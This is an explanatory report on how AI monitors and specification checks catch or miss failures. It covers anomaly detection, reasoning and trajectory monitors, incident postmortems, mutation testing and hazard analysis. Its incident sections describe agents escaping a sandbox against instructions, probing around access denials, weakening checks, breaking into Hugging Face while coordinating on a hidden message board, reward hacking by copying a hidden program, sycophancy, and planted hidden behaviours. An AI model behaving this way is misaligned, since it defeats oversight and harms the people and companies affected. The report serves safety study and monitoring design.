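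ARC now focuses on estimating from a model's weights how it will behave, including how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for examples of one. ARC also plans to observe the training process, because the structure in a finished model's weights might be too well hidden for any analysis to find. The same concern applies to a detector that receives only the finished model.

The correlation of losses already produces a usable score, so practical methods can be developed before ARC's theory is complete. But the score measures how similarly two outputs respond to changes in the weights, without defining what a reason is. Good results on planted triggers therefore don't show whether the method would distinguish honest good behaviour from strategic good behaviour.

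### What the trusted set already contains

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a set of trusted examples instead of a list of rules. It flags an output if the model produced it through a different internal process than it uses on those examples. If a particular phrase makes an agent approve a fraudulent invoice, the detector can catch this even if nobody foresaw the phrase. But it misses harmful outputs that the model produces through the same processes it uses on the trusted examples.

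A detector inside the model can miss the double payment of invoice 417. The agent pays on Monday because the invoice is valid and the supplier is approved, and it pays again on Thursday for the same reasons. If the agent never checks for earlier payments, its internal activity on Thursday contains no anomaly. The detector could catch the error only if the agent normally made that check and skipped it this time.

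Like a contaminated baseline, the trusted set can contain the failure itself. Suppose tampering accounts for 1% of the trusted cases in the diamond example, with ε at 0.5%. A set of reasons may leave out at most 0.5% of the cases, so the detector has to accept tampering as normal. In practice, a detector may still work with a little contamination. Keenan and colleagues report that their detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack.

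Contamination in the trusted set is hard to find because people usually check examples by their outputs. Keenan and colleagues point out that their method also requires the mechanisms behind those outputs to be trustworthy. If a model behaved well throughout the trusted set only to serve a hidden aim, every output would pass inspection and the detector would treat the aim as normal. Xu suggested comparing the model with an untrained one, whose random actions could not be a plan to hack the sensors, but he said he didn't quite know how to solve the problem.

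A more varied trusted set would reduce false alarms about drills and nanobots, but each added example could contain unnoticed misbehaviour. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a set that is both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI.

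## What have monitors caught and missed in deployed AI systems?

The monitors that AI companies have described using in practice check the record of what a model did and wrote, or track its scores on tests. They do not look for unusual activity inside the model. Most of the evidence about how well they work comes from the companies themselves, often after something went wrong. These accounts describe causes in detail, but they can't show how often monitors fail, because unnoticed failures go unreported.

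### Reading every session

OpenAI's staff use AI agents that write and run code inside the company. These agents can reach some internal systems, including the code and documentation of certain safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the monitor that checks them. Its expectation has two parts: what the user wanted from the session, and the company's security and compliance rules. The check works as follows:

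1. When a session ends, a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the rules.
3. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, it assigns a category and a severity level to anything suspicious.
4. The system alerts a team, whose members investigate.

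The monitor is a language model that judges an agent's actions only after they happen. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the monitor can flag the deletion but can't prevent it.

In five months the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently pursues a hidden plan.

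A monitor flagged an agent that received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the instructions made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

According to OpenAI, the monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This sounds like a detection rate of 100%. Statisticians do use two overlapping searches to estimate how much both have missed. If the monitor finds *n*₁ incidents, employees find *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

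*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, so it can mislead when both tend to find the same incidents. If the monitor has flagged everything that employees reported, *m* equals *n*₂ and the estimate is *n*₁, which would suggest that the monitor missed nothing. Suppose there were 100 incidents, of which 40 were conspicuous, such as deleted files, and 60 were subtle, such as a slightly weakened test. The monitor flags all 40 conspicuous incidents and 15 subtle ones. Employees report ten incidents, all conspicuous. Because the monitor flagged all ten, the formula estimates a total of 55 incidents, although there were 100 and the monitor missed 45 of them.

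The small sample weakens the comparison further. Even if employees' reports were a random sample of all incidents, a monitor that detects 74% of incidents would flag ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in real use. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says this test was easier than real work in several respects. The monitor also comes from the same developer as the agents it checks, so it may make some of the same errors.

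Less than 0.1% of traffic remains outside the monitor's coverage. With 30 million sessions, that could still be up to 30,000 unmonitored sessions. They come mainly from custom or local setups, so they may not resemble the rest.

### Filtering before reading

Running a large model on every session takes a lot of compute, so Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, first filters sessions with a method that needs less. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes two main layers: a statistical program that scans all traffic and picks out unusual sessions, and a language model that examines those in depth. If a case needs more attention, a further layer looks at individual tool calls and their parameters.

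In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer selects the session because it contains many repeated calls. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue. It issues a finding with "critical" severity and a probability of 95%, along with an explanation and a recommendation to limit the tool.

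The first layer compares a session with a baseline, while the second checks whether the agent has left its intended role, using categories such as tool misuse and runaway loops. A harmful session raises an alarm only if both layers flag it. If the first layer flags a share *d*₁ of harmful sessions, and the second recognises a share *d*₂ of those, the detection rate is *d*₁*d*₂.

Suppose 100 sessions in a million are harmful. The filter selects 80% of these and 1% of the harmless ones. The language model then reads the selected sessions and flags as harmful 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

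| Stage | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Selected by the statistical filter | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed by the language model | 76 | 200 | 28% |

With the filter, the language model reads only about 1% of the sessions, and more than a quarter of the final alarms are correct. But even a perfect language model would catch only 80 of the 100, because the filter never passes it the other 20. The second payment of invoice 417 would probably be among those 20. It is one ordinary call to the payment tool in a session of ordinary length, so nothing about it would trigger the filter, even if the language model would have recognised the duplicate.

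Google's catalogue example also shows how hard it is to define normal behaviour for an agent. The user might be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee taking stock, and the agent's calls would look much the same. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, an engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that his team is working on letting customers define what counts as an anomaly in their own business. Customers would write these definitions in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. This would help monitors recognise stocktaking as normal, but customers would have to write a specification, which would have omissions.

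The system analyses sessions outside the live process, so it doesn't delay the agent. A customer's program can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls. This can interrupt a long data extraction, but a harmful action that takes a single call finishes before the analysis begins. The system covers only agents that the customer has enrolled and that record their prompts and responses.

### Bugs too small for the tests

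Anthropic expects its Claude models to give users answers of the same quality whichever hardware produces them. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models caused them to fall short of this. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the bugs.

| Bug | Effect | When it began | When Anthropic began to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
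| Misconfigured servers | Answers occasionally contained very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software that picks the next word sometimes discarded the most probable one | Late August | 4 September |

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and it releases changes to a small group first. None of these revealed the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but these complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual feedback. By late August they had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

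Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay, chiefly that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question can still be right. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

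The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when they are misrouted, the error lowers its average score by 0.16 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a drop this small can't be distinguished from noise. The test would need about 560,000 questions for the drop to equal three standard errors.

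On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, under the same assumptions, the average score would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,400 questions would be enough to detect the drop. But those questions would have to go through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

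The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once the system sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up requests there too, so some users received a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. An affected user could see a large change between last week's answers and this week's, which may be why complaints were a better signal than the overall scores.

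The Thai characters, by contrast, would have been easy to detect, because a short program can check whether an English reply contains characters from another script. Nobody was checking for this, just as nobody had been checking for spacecraft signals that suddenly became constant. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after the incident.

### Three more changes in 2026

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users again reported that it had become worse, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which the checks missed for different reasons.

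On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In evaluations, the change led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought users would accept this trade, but they did not, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The evaluation results were reasonable, but the company had misjudged what its users wanted.

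The second change was a bug. Anthropic intended to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From 26 March, the program instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working, but with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test and trials by employees. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Employees were not always running the same version as customers, so their good experience was weak evidence about what customers were getting.

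Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug is weak evidence of how many other bugs the newer model would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

The bug prevented the system from reusing stored text, so it had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly. A cumulative test on the amount of text reprocessed per session might have raised an alarm without any judgment of the answers' quality.

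The third change was an instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic introduced on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing. The evaluations it had chosen showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set, and one evaluation that the first set had left out showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April and now plans to run a broad set for every such change.

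### When bad behaviour improves the scores

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks had not stopped the update.

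OpenAI had tested the new version on collections of questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. However, the tests OpenAI used to check its models against the spec did not cover sycophancy.

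The A/B test was also weak because people can prefer agreeable answers, so sycophancy may raise their approval of the model. If it does, a monitor that raises an alarm when approval falls will miss it, and testing on more users would only make the misleading result look more certain. OpenAI could instead treat any unexpected rise in approval as suspicious, but good updates also raise approval and would trigger the same alarm.

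The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem.

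Before a release, OpenAI asks experienced employees to spend time talking to the new model, and some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against the good figures and released the update.

After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

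OpenAI now says it will block a release over such qualitative concerns even when the figures look good. That policy would have worked here. To judge how reliable the testers' unease is in general, OpenAI would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

### Steps that each look acceptable

In 2026 OpenAI gave a small number of employees access to a model it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the incidents and the new monitor that followed.

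In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's rules ask participants to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to prevent outside access, and then published its result.

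Earlier models had given up on this step when they met the barrier, so people designing tests around those models had no reason to include an hour of attempts. The behaviour still broke an explicit instruction. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The leak did little damage in this case, but if the data had been confidential, closing the page soon afterwards would not have undone the harm.

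Other incidents were harder to catch with the existing controls, which examined one action at a time, blocked forbidden actions and asked the user about sensitive ones. In one run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI also reports that agents have bypassed or weakened checks that were meant to cover their behaviour, which is a different failure from having no check for it.

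OpenAI responded with trajectory-level monitoring ("trajectory" is its word for a trace). The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to continue. The research prototypes that check a trace against written rules also connect events over time, but somebody has to write each rule. OpenAI's monitor assesses more broadly where the sequence is heading.

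The model's reasoning helped in the case of the private solutions, because the model openly stated what it was doing and why. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions has strong evidence in such a case, but it would have less if a model pursued the same aim without writing it down.

Long sessions also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose a monitor wrongly objects to one harmless action in 10,000. A session with 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of at least one false alarm, but a session with 5,000 actions has a chance of

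1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If each alarm pauses the work until somebody responds, a model meant to run overnight will often be paused by morning. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

OpenAI tested the new system by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating may be partly due to luck, because in two of the missed cases the model tried to do something and failed. In one, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on one unit of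 a shared computing system, but the command timed out.

Some of the improvement in the test could be chance, because the model doesn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour when it runs again. More importantly, all the situations came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account on 20 July.

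### Alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, an internal evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to solve the tasks inside a closed environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems because they inferred that the solutions might be there.

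OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. The agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | In early July, the message board's existence was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response |
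| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service failed, an alert led responders to evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
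| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began an investigation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link and shut down the evaluation |

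The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and none of OpenAI's alarms identified it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected the attack on its systems and analysed it largely with its own AI. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. OpenAI discovered whose agents they were several days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report by saying that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The table supports this. On 27 June, the security tool detected a deviation and investigators correctly identified the agents and the message board, but the decision that followed was wrong. This may have been because ExploitGym is a test of hacking, and suspicious network activity looks less alarming when it comes from agents whose task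 is to attack something, even if they are attacking the wrong target.

A second gap was that OpenAI had focused its monitors of models' written reasoning, including those for its internal coding agents, on coding work and not on research runs such as this evaluation. The company had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The millions of coding sessions without a highest-severity alert therefore provided no evidence about research runs, where the most serious incident occurred.

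OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested a second safeguard on records from the incident, a model that reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it was tested on. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the company and concern an incident it had already studied in detail. A fair assessment of the monitor would also need to count the false alarms it raises during evaluations in which agents are supposed to hack.

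At an earlier stage, during training, an automatic grader missed cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, using only the outputs the hidden program gave for inputs the agent submitted. The agent instead gained access to the hidden program and copied it exactly. The grader rewarded the submission because it checked the result and not how the agent had obtained it. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Each reward for cheating made further cheating more likely, but the scores looked like progress.

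The evaluation gave the agents many chances to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. A monitor could therefore give extra attention to long runs on tasks that no model has solved, without having to understand any single message.

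OpenAI is extending its reasoning monitors and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It now also expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because the responders had already established that the activity was real.

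## How can omissions be found before they cause harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote many of their new tests after an incident exposed a gap in the old ones. Developers can also look for omissions before anything goes wrong. They can't list what they have forgotten, so they start from something they have, such as a recording of a normal run, a list of losses they want to avoid, or people willing to attack the system.

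### Changing the system on purpose

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, checks whether a program's tests catch mistakes. Programmers make a small change to the program and run the tests again. If the changed program, called a mutant, still passes, the tests would not have caught that mistake.

The same method works on a specification. If a program and its mutant behave differently but both satisfy the specification, the specification leaves open which behaviour is right. This may be an omission, or it may be deliberate, since a rule that a list must be sorted should not specify how to sort it.

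The invoice company can edit recorded runs, though it can't easily edit the code of a neural network. A small program takes a harmless run and repeats a step, deletes one, swaps two or changes a value. The company then gives the altered run to the monitor.

| Change to a recorded run | Does it break one of the three rules? | Would the company object? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier with one not on the list | Yes | Yes | The rule works |
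| Delete the sign-off before a payment of 12,000 euros | Yes | Yes | The rule works |
| Swap the order of two small payments | No | No | The rules leave this open on purpose |
| Repeat the payment of invoice 417 | No | Yes | Omission |
| Change the supplier's bank account number | No | Yes | The monitor never receives the account number |

"Repeat a step" is a general operation that the program can apply to any run, so the company can discover the double payment without having anticipated it. The third column takes the most work, because somebody has to judge every mutant that breaks no rule. A run with 50 steps has 50 possible repetitions, 50 deletions and 49 swaps of neighbouring steps, and most of these are harmless.

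In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) give a hardware example that resembles the double payment. A circuit grants two users access to a shared resource, under the rule that every grant to the first user must be followed by a grant to the second. On one path through the circuit, the second user receives two grants after at most one to the first. When the researchers removed the extra grant, the circuit still satisfied the rule, because the rule does not require the numbers of grants to match. They add that the designer has probably also overlooked any behaviour the specification misses, since the designer often writes the specification.

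Engineers need a different check when they delete part of a system's behaviour, because a rule that holds for everything the system does also holds for what remains. Chockler and colleagues therefore check whether the deletion makes the rule hold only vacuously, as "every request is eventually granted" does in a system that receives no requests. If so, the rule concerned the deleted behaviour. If the rule still holds non-vacuously, it may have nothing to do with that behaviour, which is a reason to look for a missing rule.

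*Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) describes an earlier method that works without mutants. It builds a state machine that contains every behaviour the specification allows and compares it with the design. If the specification allows a state that the design never enters, either the specification is too loose or the designer forgot to build something. The comparison can't determine which, but it gives the engineer a specific state to examine.

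They tried this on a similar circuit with two users. They deleted the rule that only one user may hold a grant at a time, and changed the circuit to break that rule. A model checker confirmed that the changed circuit satisfied all the remaining rules. The comparison then reported a permitted state in which both users held a grant, which made the missing rule easy to identify.

When the comparison finds no such differences, the rules describe the design completely and the engineer can stop writing them. Few specifications should be that complete. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are incomplete by nature, so many of the differences are irrelevant, and that their method could handle only small circuits. The method also needs a complete model of the system, which nobody has for an AI agent.

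### Omissions in verified software

Mutation has found serious omissions in software that experts had already verified mathematically. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* (Ji and Xu, 2023) applied it to the Diem Payment Network, the core of a planned digital currency, and to s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted internet connections. Specialists in formal verification had written both specifications.

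Their tool, FAST, makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus or increasing a constant by one. It then runs the original proof on each changed version, called a mutant. Diem was small enough for the tool to try a change at every possible place. For s2n, the tool used an evolutionary search. Mutants that caused fewer proof errors, or errors of a new kind, were more likely to be changed again.

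| | Diem | s2n |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the tool could change the code | 404 | 6,772 |
| Mutants that still passed the proof | 16 | 348 |
| Mutants that the researchers examined | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed omissions | 13 | 21 |
| Harmless | 3 | 1 |

One of the Diem omissions could have led to a double payment. After each transaction, the program adds 1 to a counter in the sender's account. Without this step, an attacker can resubmit an old transaction and have the network carry it out again. The specification set many requirements for the function that updates the counter, but it did not require the counter to increase, so the proof still succeeded when FAST changed the 1 to 0. The developers added the missing rule, along with rules for the other 12 omissions.

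To decide which surviving mutants matter, FAST runs the program's ordinary tests on them. If a mutant satisfies the specification but fails a test, someone thought that behaviour worth testing, but the specification omits it. The idea is that different people write the specification, the code and the tests, so they are unlikely to forget the same thing. The results only partly support this. Tests exposed 8 of the 13 omissions in Diem, and only 4 of those before the developers improved their test setup. The other 5 were missing from both the specification and the tests, so a person had to find them among the surviving mutants. In s2n, 6 of the 21 omissions were missing from both.

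The proportion of omissions among the 22 examined s2n mutants is weak evidence about the other 326 survivors, because Ji and Xu gave priority to mutants that failed a test. They also chose which 26 kinds of change to make. A change to existing code can reveal that the specification ignores a step only if the programmers included that step. If the programmers had left out the counter, for example, the mutation that changed its 1 to a 0 would have been impossible.

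The invoice company faces the same limit. Its program repeats, deletes, swaps and alters single steps, so it will not produce a month in which the agent pays every bill early and overdraws the account. The share of harmful mutants that break a rule is also a poor estimate of the share of real failures the monitor will catch, because the mix of real failures differs from the mix of mutants.

### Starting from the loss

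A hazard analysis starts with the harm and works backwards. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT because many accidents happen without anything breaking. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that deploying the landing legs shook the sensors in the lander's feet, and the computer mistook the resulting signal for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) points out that the vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal as required and the computer stopped the engines as specified. The engineers knew that the legs would cause false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention this.

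STPA has four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent, and the conditions of the system that could lead to them. For the invoice company, a loss is money paid that it does not owe, and the hazardous condition is that a supplier has received more than the company owes it.
2. The analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The agent sends payment orders to the bank, and the bank sends confirmations to the agent.
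3. They take each command and consider how it could lead to a loss.
4. They look for reasons why the system might give that command, or why a correct command might have no effect.

The third step is systematic because a command can be hazardous in only a few ways. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* sorts these into four types, and the table shows how they apply to the command "pay this invoice".

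| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The agent overlooks an invoice, and the supplier stops delivering |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe | The agent pays an invoice that it has already paid |
| The command comes too early or too late | The agent pays before the goods have arrived |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps paying monthly invoices after a contract has ended |

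None of these examples breaks any of the company's three rules. The fourth step is to identify possible causes. Every controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. If the bank's confirmation arrives late, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The company can then add a rule requiring the agent to check with the bank before repeating a payment.

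The handbook warns analysts not to define hazards as deviations from specified functions, because this assumes that the specified functions are safe. A deviation detector depends on the same assumption. An analyst who instead starts from the hazard "the supplier has received too much" can find a cause that involves no deviation.

According to Leveson and Thomas, many comparisons with older methods have shown that STPA finds every cause the others find and more, at much lower cost. In some of these comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the answer comes from outside the analysis. But the claims come from people who developed and teach the method, and their handbook gives no figures.

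STPA still depends on the list of losses. If nobody at the company lists "the account goes into overdraft", the analysts have no reason to ask which payments could cause it. This list is short, so it is much easier to review than a list of forbidden behaviours. The handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten hazardous conditions at the level of the whole system. The fourth step is less reliable, since it requires people to imagine how the hazard could arise. The handbook describes car ferries in Washington State that were held up because rental cars could not drive off them. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the movement of the ferry had triggered it. To foresee this, an analyst at the rental company would have had to consider what happens when a car is parked on a ferry.

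### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have an international standard for such cases, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though no component has failed. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway because its camera misidentifies a picture of a person on the back of a lorry as a pedestrian. The camera and the brakes work as designed, but the design does not deal with that situation.

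The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting where it may drive itself. The unknown hazardous scenarios correspond to the failures that monitoring misses. Developers have to search for them, for example with randomised simulations and long test drives.

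No amount of searching can prove that no omissions remain, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. If a hazardous event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So if an accountant thoroughly rechecks 3,000 randomly chosen payments and finds nothing wrong, the rate of harmful payments could still be 0.1%, or one every five days at 200 payments a day. This estimate also assumes that the accountant would recognise a harmful payment and that future payments will resemble past ones.

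### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks are inefficient when failures are rare, and a search guided by the system's own uncertainty misses cases where the system is confidently wrong. To find such cases, Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost asked people on the internet in *Beat the Machine* (2015) to look for web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as pages with hate speech that it would label harmless. The reward increased with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

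People found more errors this way than the usual methods did, including many more that the classifier had made with confidence. Many of the errors belonged to coherent groups of pages that the classifier had missed completely, so one submission could lead developers to a whole class of failures.

The invoice company could offer its accountants a bonus for each invoice they submit that the agent pays without hesitation but shouldn't. An accountant would probably submit a duplicate within the first hour. This method doesn't need a list of rules, but someone must decide whether the agent was really wrong to pay each invoice. It also finds only the errors that participants think to test for. Accountants will look for accounting tricks, and are less likely to try hiding a phrase that makes the agent approve the invoice.

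### Auditing with other models

AI developers now use language models to do some of this searching. In 2025 Anthropic described an agent that investigates another model by talking to it and examining its internal activity. The researchers tested the agent on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Single investigations uncovered the aim 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

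*Petri*, a tool that Kai Fronsdal and colleagues released in the same year, uses one model to simulate users and tools in conversations with the model under test, and another to score the transcripts. By reading transcripts from a trial with 111 starting instructions and 14 models, the researchers found that models sometimes tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A rule against unauthorised disclosure might cover this, but few people writing one would have thought of such a case.

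*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tests which tools help such an auditor. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the model does not admit to when asked. Their investigating agent did best with tools that use another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it used them badly or misread their results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a detection rate from one set of models does not apply to another.

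These success rates apply to behaviours that researchers chose and planted. In a real audit, nobody knows what there is to find, so an auditor that reports nothing may be right or may have missed something. The scoring model also works from a list of concerning behaviours. If the list doesn't include double payments, the auditor could cause one in a simulated conversation without anyone noticing. Researchers can reduce this problem by reading some transcripts themselves, including low-scoring ones.

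### Where models disagree about the rules

A specification for a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a long document of principles written in ordinary language. Its gaps are harder to find than those in three rules about invoices, because almost every situation falls under some principle. The problem is more often that two principles conflict or that one is too vague to settle the case.

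Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to find omissions. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a company's profit and fairness to its customers. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

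Comparing only OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's published specification, was more informative than comparing models from different companies, because each company has its own principles. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as on other requests. Some of these cases revealed principles that contradict each other. In others, several answers were compatible with the text, so the specification did not settle what a good answer was. Language models acting as judges also disagreed about whether particular answers complied, which suggests that the wording was part of the difficulty.

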